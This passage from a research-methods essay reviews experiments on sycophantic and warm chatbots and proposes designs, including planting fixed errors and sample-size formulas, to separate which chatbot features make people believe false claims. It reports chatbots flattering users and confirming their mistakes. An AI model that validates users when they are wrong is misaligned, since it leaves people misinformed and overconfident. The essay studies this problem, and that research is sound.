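Another set of experiments did find that kind of shift. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues report that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The one-sided facts the chatbots presented drove this change, while validation affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. This is fairly direct evidence that agreement and praise have different effects, though the experiments measured attitudes, not belief in false statements.

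Sycophancy had its clearest effects when researchers compared it with criticism or with examples that contradicted people. When they compared sycophantic chatbots with ordinary ones, they detected no difference in political knowledge, in success in the number game or, in Naveed and Fain's experiment, in trust. Ordinary chatbots may already be agreeable enough that more sycophancy adds little in a short conversation. If so, these null results would provide little evidence of how much harm the usual level of agreement does.

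### Warning people about flattery

If sycophancy works by making people trust a chatbot too much, a warning might help. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that treated their behaviour as justified. Everyone used the same chatbot, but the banner above the chat varied. One group saw no banner, and another read only that the chatbot was an AI. A third read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth also read that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

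The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings reduced trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and each reduced trust in its ability by 0.11. People also saw it as less objective and were less keen to use it again. But neither warning significantly changed how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends.

The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The explicit warnings lowered people's sense of being right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, almost as much as they lowered trust in the chatbot's ability. The intervals for these estimates extend to about 0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers chose as the smallest effect of interest, so a small benefit is still possible. The estimates for making amends, however, were close to zero.

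The warnings also lowered trust by less than 0.2 standard deviations, which is too little to show whether trust matters. Even if people's sense of being right depended entirely on trust, a drop that small would have changed it only slightly. Cheng's comparison between a human and an AI adviser is more informative because it changed trust much more.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may influence people by making them feel understood and validated, which the warnings did not change. But the warnings also did not change the chatbot's verdict or reasons, and those alone could explain why people still felt they were right.

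### How much is left for praise to explain?

In personal disputes, sycophancy probably doesn't make people trust a false answer much more. Only the warning labels and Cheng's comparisons of style and source kept the chatbot on the same side of the argument, and none of these had a significant effect on how right people felt. Changing which side the chatbot took moved that rating by one to two points out of seven.

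The number game also included a chatbot instructed to validate people enthusiastically but not told which sequences to show. With that chatbot, 11.8% of people found the rule, compared with 5.9% for the default model. The two chatbots showed different sequences, so the comparison is loose, but it provides no evidence that enthusiasm made people worse at the task.

The question is more open for factual errors. The closest evidence is the borderline result in *The Decision to Verify* that people accepted more wrong answers from a warm chatbot. That chatbot used emojis and emotional language as well as praise.

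An example with partly invented numbers can compare the two effects. Suppose people with mistaken beliefs ask a chatbot 100 questions. It confirms 30 of their mistakes, and they accept 60% of those, leaving 18 false beliefs. If warmth training adds 11 errors, as it did on average when users suggested a wrong answer, and people still accept 60%, they end up with about 25 false beliefs. To do as much harm without adding errors, praise would have to raise acceptance from 60% to 82%. Taken at face value, the estimate from *The Decision to Verify* implies an increase to about 76%, with an interval from 62% to 85%. Praise could therefore do hardly any harm, or as much as the extra errors.

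A chatbot's agreement might also make people more likely to believe its later errors. Someone whose chatbot took their side in a quarrel with their sister may trust it slightly more the next day, when they ask about blood pressure tablets and get a false answer. Cheng's participants reported more trust in the chatbot and more willingness to return to it after it expressed approval, but the experiment ended before they could ask about anything else.

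## Which experiments could separate these factors?

Two kinds of experiment, used together, could separate most of these factors. One would show people fixed texts that differ in only one or two features. The other would compare live chats with written versions of the same conversations. Both would need hundreds of people per group, dozens of claims and a careful record of what each person read.

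### Belief as a function of seven factors

Let B be how strongly a reader believes a false claim, on a scale from 0 to 100. It depends on seven features of what they see:

B = f(content, wording, format, interactivity, label, persona, praise)

Tailoring and agreement with a user's mistakes come under content here, because both change which claims people read.

The effect of one factor is the change in B when that factor alone changes. For format, it would be:

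f(content, wording, chat window, …) − f(content, wording, web page, …)

To test one factor, an experiment must keep the others the same in both conditions, but the result may depend on how those others are set. The invented figures below show average belief in a false claim.

| | Neutral persona | Warm persona |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | 40 | 42 |
| Live chat | 44 | 52 |

Warmth adds 2 points to a fixed text and 8 to a live chat. The 6-point difference is the interaction between warmth and live chat.

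Together the two features add 12 points, but how many of those come from warmth depends on which feature is added first. If a designer starts with the neutral fixed text and adds warmth first, warmth contributes 2 points and live chat 10. If live chat is added first, it contributes 4 and warmth 8. Averaging the two orders gives 5 for warmth and 7 for live chat, but averaging is only a convention.

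No experiment can vary these factors freely, because some combinations don't exist. For example, a reader can't get replies from a printed page, and "Great question!" makes no sense to someone who hasn't asked one.

### Fixed text in several formats

The simplest design, used by Anderl and colleagues, keeps the text identical and changes how it is presented. It can isolate the effects of layout, moving text and source labels. It can't test interactivity, because participants only watch or read.

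Results from fixed text may also fail to carry over to real conversations. Anderl and colleagues expected the effect of conversation to be stronger in live use. But in *Vignettes or Bots* (2026), Schuetzler, Wells and colleagues found that a human name and a typing indicator made a chatbot seem more human to people who saw a prepared scenario, but had no detectable effect on people who chatted with it. This doesn't prove that the effects differ between the two settings, and seeming human isn't the same as being believed, but it is a reason to repeat any important finding in live chat. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), most experiments on AI persuasion use simple one-off tasks, such as rating a single static message.

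Fixed text works well for testing explanations. Anderl and colleagues suggest changing social presence directly, for example by reminding encyclopedia readers that people wrote the entries. If social presence increases belief, the reminder should make readers more likely to believe the encyclopedia's errors. This test would give better evidence than asking people how much presence they felt.

### Crossing several cues at once

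A factorial experiment randomly assigns people to every combination of several features. *Wild Narratives* (2024), a study of chatbots that represent animals, crossed verbal, non-verbal and identity cues, with 30 people in each of the eight combinations.

Because every participant helps to estimate the effect of every cue, the 240 people provide a comparison of 120 against 120 for each cue. That is enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. An interaction between two cues would have to be twice as large, about 0.72, to be detected as reliably. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) crossed three kinds of avatar with two language styles, with about 27 people per combination. Its comparison of the two styles could reliably detect only differences of about 0.44 standard deviations or more. Groups of this size are too small for studying belief in errors, where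 even the difference between an entire chat layout and an article was under half a standard deviation.

Seven factors with two settings each would produce 128 combinations, so crossing three or four is more realistic. A good first experiment would show one fixed answer in a chat window and vary the label, persona and praise. Researchers should add the praise as a separate sentence, because asking an LLM to rewrite the whole answer could also change its claims or length.

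### Removing one feature at a time

Costello and colleagues started with a complete dialogue and removed one feature at a time. This design shows how much less persuasive a product would be without each feature. In the invented table above, removing warmth from the live chat lowers belief by 8 points, while adding it to the fixed text raises belief by only 2.

Removing one feature at a time from the full product can miss features that substitute for each other. Suppose either warmth or live chat is enough to raise belief from 40 to 52, and having both adds nothing more. Removing either one would then make no difference, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary features in combination.

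It is also hard to remove only one feature of a conversation by changing the AI's instructions. In one study, telling the AI to inform people instead of persuading them also reduced its rapport-building by 1.42 standard deviations. Asking for short replies halved their length but also reduced rapport-building by 1.12 standard deviations. Neither change detectably weakened the dialogue's effect on belief, so these side effects don't undermine the study's conclusion. If the effect had weakened, it would have been unclear which feature was responsible.

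### One message against a whole dialogue

Comparing a single tailored message with a dialogue shows what further exchange adds only if both contain the same claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with 200-word static messages on UK political issues. Conversations shifted opinions by 2.94 percentage points more than the static message with GPT-4o (41% more persuasive) and by 3.60 points more with GPT-4.5 (52% more persuasive). Conversations across the research averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

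The researchers did not match the claims in the conversation and the static message. They found that persuasion strategies were about 0.30 points more persuasive for each additional factual claim. If that relationship also held between formats, 10 to 12 extra claims in the conversation would explain the whole gap. This is only a correlation between strategies, but it is a reason to match the claims. Researchers can do this by fixing a list of claims in advance, or by writing the static message afterwards from a transcript of the conversation.

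### Live chat, replayed chat and article

In a yoked design, researchers record one person's live session and show it to someone else as fixed material. *Building a responsive teacher* (Lee, Kanakogi and Hiraki, 2015) used this design to test a cartoon tutor that taught Korean words to 30 Japanese students. For half of them, the tutor responded to their eye movements, waiting until they looked at the right picture. The other half watched recordings from those sessions. The live group learned more words, by 1.24 standard deviations, though with 15 people per group the true difference could be from about 0.5 to 2.0.

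The live group and the group that watched recordings did not see the same material. When students in the live group were slow to look at the right picture, the tutor said, "Please follow my lead." In a pilot test, this remark made the tutor seem unreliable to people watching a recording, who may have been looking at the right picture already. Lee and colleagues therefore excluded every session that contained it. That left seven recordings for 15 people, all from the students who had followed the tutor best.

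A chatbot experiment would have three groups. One would chat live with a chatbot that makes a planted error, another would read transcripts of those chats, and a third would read the same claims as articles. In principle, the difference in belief in the error between the live chat and transcript groups is the effect of interactivity, and the difference between the transcript and article groups is the effect of the conversational format.

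However, someone reading another person's chat loses the tailoring as well as the interaction. A reader who worries about cost may get a transcript that discusses only dizziness, which might even convince them less than a general leaflet would. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that donation appeals personalised to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones.

To fix this, researchers could first ask everyone to write down their main worry, pair people who share a worry, and randomly assign one person in each pair to chat live and the other to read that chat. A third group would read a chat with someone who had a different worry. A fourth would read an article that addresses their own worry using the claims from a chat about that worry. The belief ratings below, from 1 to 7, are invented.

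| What the person gets | Can reply | Addresses own worry | Chat layout | Belief in the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live chat | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.9 |
| Transcript, same worry | No | Yes | Yes | 4.7 |
| Transcript, different worry | No | No | Yes | 4.3 |
| Article, same worry | No | Yes | No | 4.6 |

Interactivity adds 0.2 points here, tailoring 0.4 and the chat layout 0.1. Researchers using an ordinary yoked design would compare the live chat with the transcript about a different worry. They would find a difference of 0.6 points and attribute all of it to interactivity, which is three times its true effect.

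The 0.4 for tailoring includes both the benefit of a relevant answer and any harm from an irrelevant one. Adding a general article that addresses no particular worry would help separate the two effects. The matching would also get worse as a chat went on, because two people with the same worry may ask different second questions. Researchers could limit chats to two or three turns, or have people choose questions from a menu with prepared answers. With a menu, a reader could choose all their questions in advance and get the answers on one page.

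Another experiment could test whether believing that an exchange is live affects whether people believe a chatbot's errors. *I see you, you see me* describes an experiment by Gregory and colleagues in which people watched footage of a person in a waiting room. The researchers told some that it was live and others that it was recorded. In a chatbot version, researchers would show everyone the same prepared replies in the same window but tell only half that the chatbot was writing them live.

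### Planting an error in a live chat

Telling a model to make things up is not a dependable way to plant an error. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points compared with a standard instruction to use information. A more controlled procedure would have five steps:

1. Researchers write the false claim as a fixed sentence.
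2. Software, not the model, inserts that sentence into the first reply.
3. The model writes the rest of the conversation from a fixed list of other claims.
4. A second program checks each reply before the user sees it, and rejects any that repeat or correct the error without permission.
5. If the user questions the claim, the chatbot either stands by it without offering new evidence or admits the mistake, depending on a rule assigned at random.

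The last step would show how much a chatbot's response to doubt affects whether people believe its errors. To estimate the average effect in everyday use, researchers would also need to know how often ordinary chatbots defend their errors, which they could learn by studying real conversations.

Alavi and colleagues have already built part of this system. After each turn, their software checked which of the five required facts the chatbot had mentioned and gave the model a list of the missing ones. Users could end the session only after seeing all five. The software recorded whether each fact had appeared but not how many times. With 43 people across three formats, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than one standard deviation.

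*The Decision to Verify* used a simpler method that works well for short answers. The page showed everyone the chatbot's right or wrong answer from the start, and further chat was optional. People had to wait ten seconds before moving on and then say which option the chatbot had chosen, which ensured that they had all noticed the answer whether or not they used the chat. The study also shows why researchers should recheck their facts just before an experiment, because Suriname had the most forest per person when the study ran, but Guyana has since overtaken it.

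### Auditing the transcripts

Researchers should then count how often the chatbot in each transcript stated the error, repeated it, gave a reason for it, expressed doubt about it or withdrew it. They should also note when the user repeated it.

AI can help check large numbers of conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues used it to assess 466,769 claims. Its counts of claims correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers, and its accuracy scores at 0.84. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee correct counts, because a program that found exactly twice as many claims as the fact-checkers would still correlate perfectly with them. If an experiment plants only one error, it would be safer to have two people independently read every passage where the subject comes up.

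Researchers should include the same number of mentions of the error in the matched transcript and article, or assign the number of repetitions at random. Simply adjusting the results for the number of mentions would be a mistake. Suppose doubters argue with the chatbot and see the error four times, while everyone else sees it once. The doubters may still believe it less, which would make repetition appear to reduce belief.

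### A textbook with the same error

Research on tutoring offers a model for the missing comparison with a textbook. *When are tutorial dialogues more effective than reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) reports seven physics experiments that compared dialogue with less interactive teaching of the same content. Dialogue was reliably better when beginners studied material written for people who had taken college physics. When the material suited the students' level, dialogue had no reliable advantage over text.

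A chatbot might make an error more believable by making it easier to understand. A beginner who gives up on a difficult false explanation in a textbook might accept it after a chatbot simplifies it. To rule this out, researchers should write the matched textbook page at its readers' level. They could also vary the difficulty to study this effect.

The page should contain the same claims as the chat, in the same order and with the same degree of certainty. The error should have identical wording and appear the same number of times in both, and any picture should appear in both. Both groups should have the same time limit and access to search engines.

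The textbook's reputation is a separate factor, so the experiment should vary the source label too:

| | Source label: textbook | Source label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook page | A normal textbook page | A page that says AI wrote it |
| Chat window | A chatbot quoting a textbook | A chatbot answering in its own name |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of format, and comparing the columns would show the effect of the label. An experiment with only the top left and bottom right groups would find little difference in belief if a trusted publisher's label raised belief as much as the chat window did.

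### What to measure

Participants should rate true claims as well as false ones, so that researchers can measure discernment. Errors should be fairly rare. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues gave 252 learners feedback on maths problems. The feedback contained errors in none, half or all cases, and another group got no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong still learned more than those who got none. The researchers suggest that these learners noticed the mistakes and spent more time on the feedback. Experiments in which half the answers are wrong could therefore make people more suspicious than they would be in everyday use. One error in ten answers might be more realistic, though it would require more participants.

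The experiment also needs many false claims, because the effect of a format will vary from one claim to another. Suppose a chat window raises belief by 0.2 standard deviations on average, but the effects for individual claims have a standard deviation of 0.2 around that average. With two claims, the standard error (the typical error in the estimate) is at least 0.2 ÷ √2, or 0.14, however many people take part. An 80% chance of detecting the effect requires a standard error of about 0.07, which would take at least eight claims even with unlimited participants. With 40 claims, variation between them would contribute only 0.03. Each participant can read a random selection of the 40.

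Experiments should measure behaviour as well as collect ratings. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that telling an AI to provide information made it better at changing attitudes but not at changing behaviour. In its second study, an information strategy was among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for changing behaviour, such as signing a petition. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's style changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations. In a test of factual errors, participants could bet part of their payment on each claim or make a choice that depends on it.

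At least one version of the experiment should let people check the answers. Anderl and colleagues excluded the 94 people who said they had looked things up. That makes sense for studying how people judge a text, but it could hide an important difference in how often people check. Suppose 30% of people check an error on a web page and only 10% check it in a chat. Even if people found both versions equally believable, the chat would leave more of them misinformed. Researchers should log the pages people open, as *The Decision to Verify* did, and keep everyone in the analysis.

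Delayed tests would show whether the effects last. In Hackenburg and colleagues' research, 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month. These tests should include new claims as well as the original ones, because a conversation can change a person's belief without improving their judgement. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found no lasting improvement in people's ability to tell what was true.

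A delayed test leaves people misinformed until it is over, so it should use only harmless errors, such as a wrong date for a shipwreck. If researchers use false health claims at all, they should correct them before participants leave.

### How many people?

The sample size depends on the smallest effect that researchers want to detect. Anderl and colleagues treated anything below 0.2 standard deviations as too small to matter in practice. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about:

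2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power). For a difference of 0.2, this gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04, or about 392 people per group and 784 in all.

An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate includes random error from four groups instead of two. This changes the first number in the formula from 2 to 4. Detecting an interaction of 0.2 in a 2 by 2 design therefore takes about 784 people in each of the four groups, or 3,136 in all.

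| What the experiment tests | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A difference of 0.2 | 392 | 784 |
| A difference of 0.1 | 1,568 | 3,136 |
| An interaction of 0.2 | 784 | 3,136 |
| An interaction of 0.1 | 3,136 | 12,544 |
| Equivalence to within 0.2 | 428 | 856 |

An interaction of 0.2 standard deviations is quite large. It would mean, for example, that warmth raises belief by 0.3 standard deviations in a live chat but only 0.1 in a fixed text. If the true effects were 0.2 and 0.1, the interaction would be only 0.1, and the experiment would need more than 12,000 people to detect it.

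Asking each person for several ratings reduces the number of participants needed. If each person rates four false claims, and one person's ratings correlate at 0.3, about 186 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2. This calculation ignores variation between claims, which adding participants can't remove.

The last row of the table is for an equivalence test, which can show that a factor makes little difference. To pass, the whole 90% confidence interval must fit inside a range that researchers chose in advance, here −0.2 to 0.2. With 428 people per group, the interval has an 80% chance of fitting when the true difference is zero.

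Bayes factors can also help assess such results, by comparing how likely the data are if two approaches work equally well with how likely they are if they don't. Costello and colleagues found a Bayes factor of about 9 in favor of informing people working as well as trying to persuade them. The Bayes factor in favor of a single message working as well as a full dialogue was only 2.1, which is weak evidence.

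### Does only the total effect matter?

One objection to separating these factors is that people use a whole chatbot, never a persona or a typing effect on its own, so perhaps only the chatbot's total effect matters.

For a regulator who wants to know how much harm a chatbot does, the best experiment would randomly assign people to use either a real chatbot or the source they would otherwise have used. It would let each source make its own errors instead of matching the content, and count the false beliefs and bad decisions that followed.

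Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the result would depend on what the chatbot replaced. The same chatbot may look helpful compared with no information, about as good as an internet search, and worse than material written by experts. The choice of comparison also matters in law, because the EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI techniques that lead people to make a harmful decision they "would not have otherwise taken". According to Tappin, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify what the comparison should be.

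The total effect doesn't show a designer what to change. If a chatbot misleads more people than a search engine only because it makes more errors, removing its friendly persona won't help, and the company should work on accuracy. If both tools make the same number of errors but the chatbot's persona makes its errors more convincing, changing its tone could solve the problem. A regulator who wants to require a particular remedy, such as a label or a less friendly tone, also needs to know the separate effects.

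Designers should measure those effects in the product they plan to change. In the invented example at the start of this section, a neutral tone would lower belief in errors by 8 points in the live chat, but a test on fixed text would show a drop of only 2.
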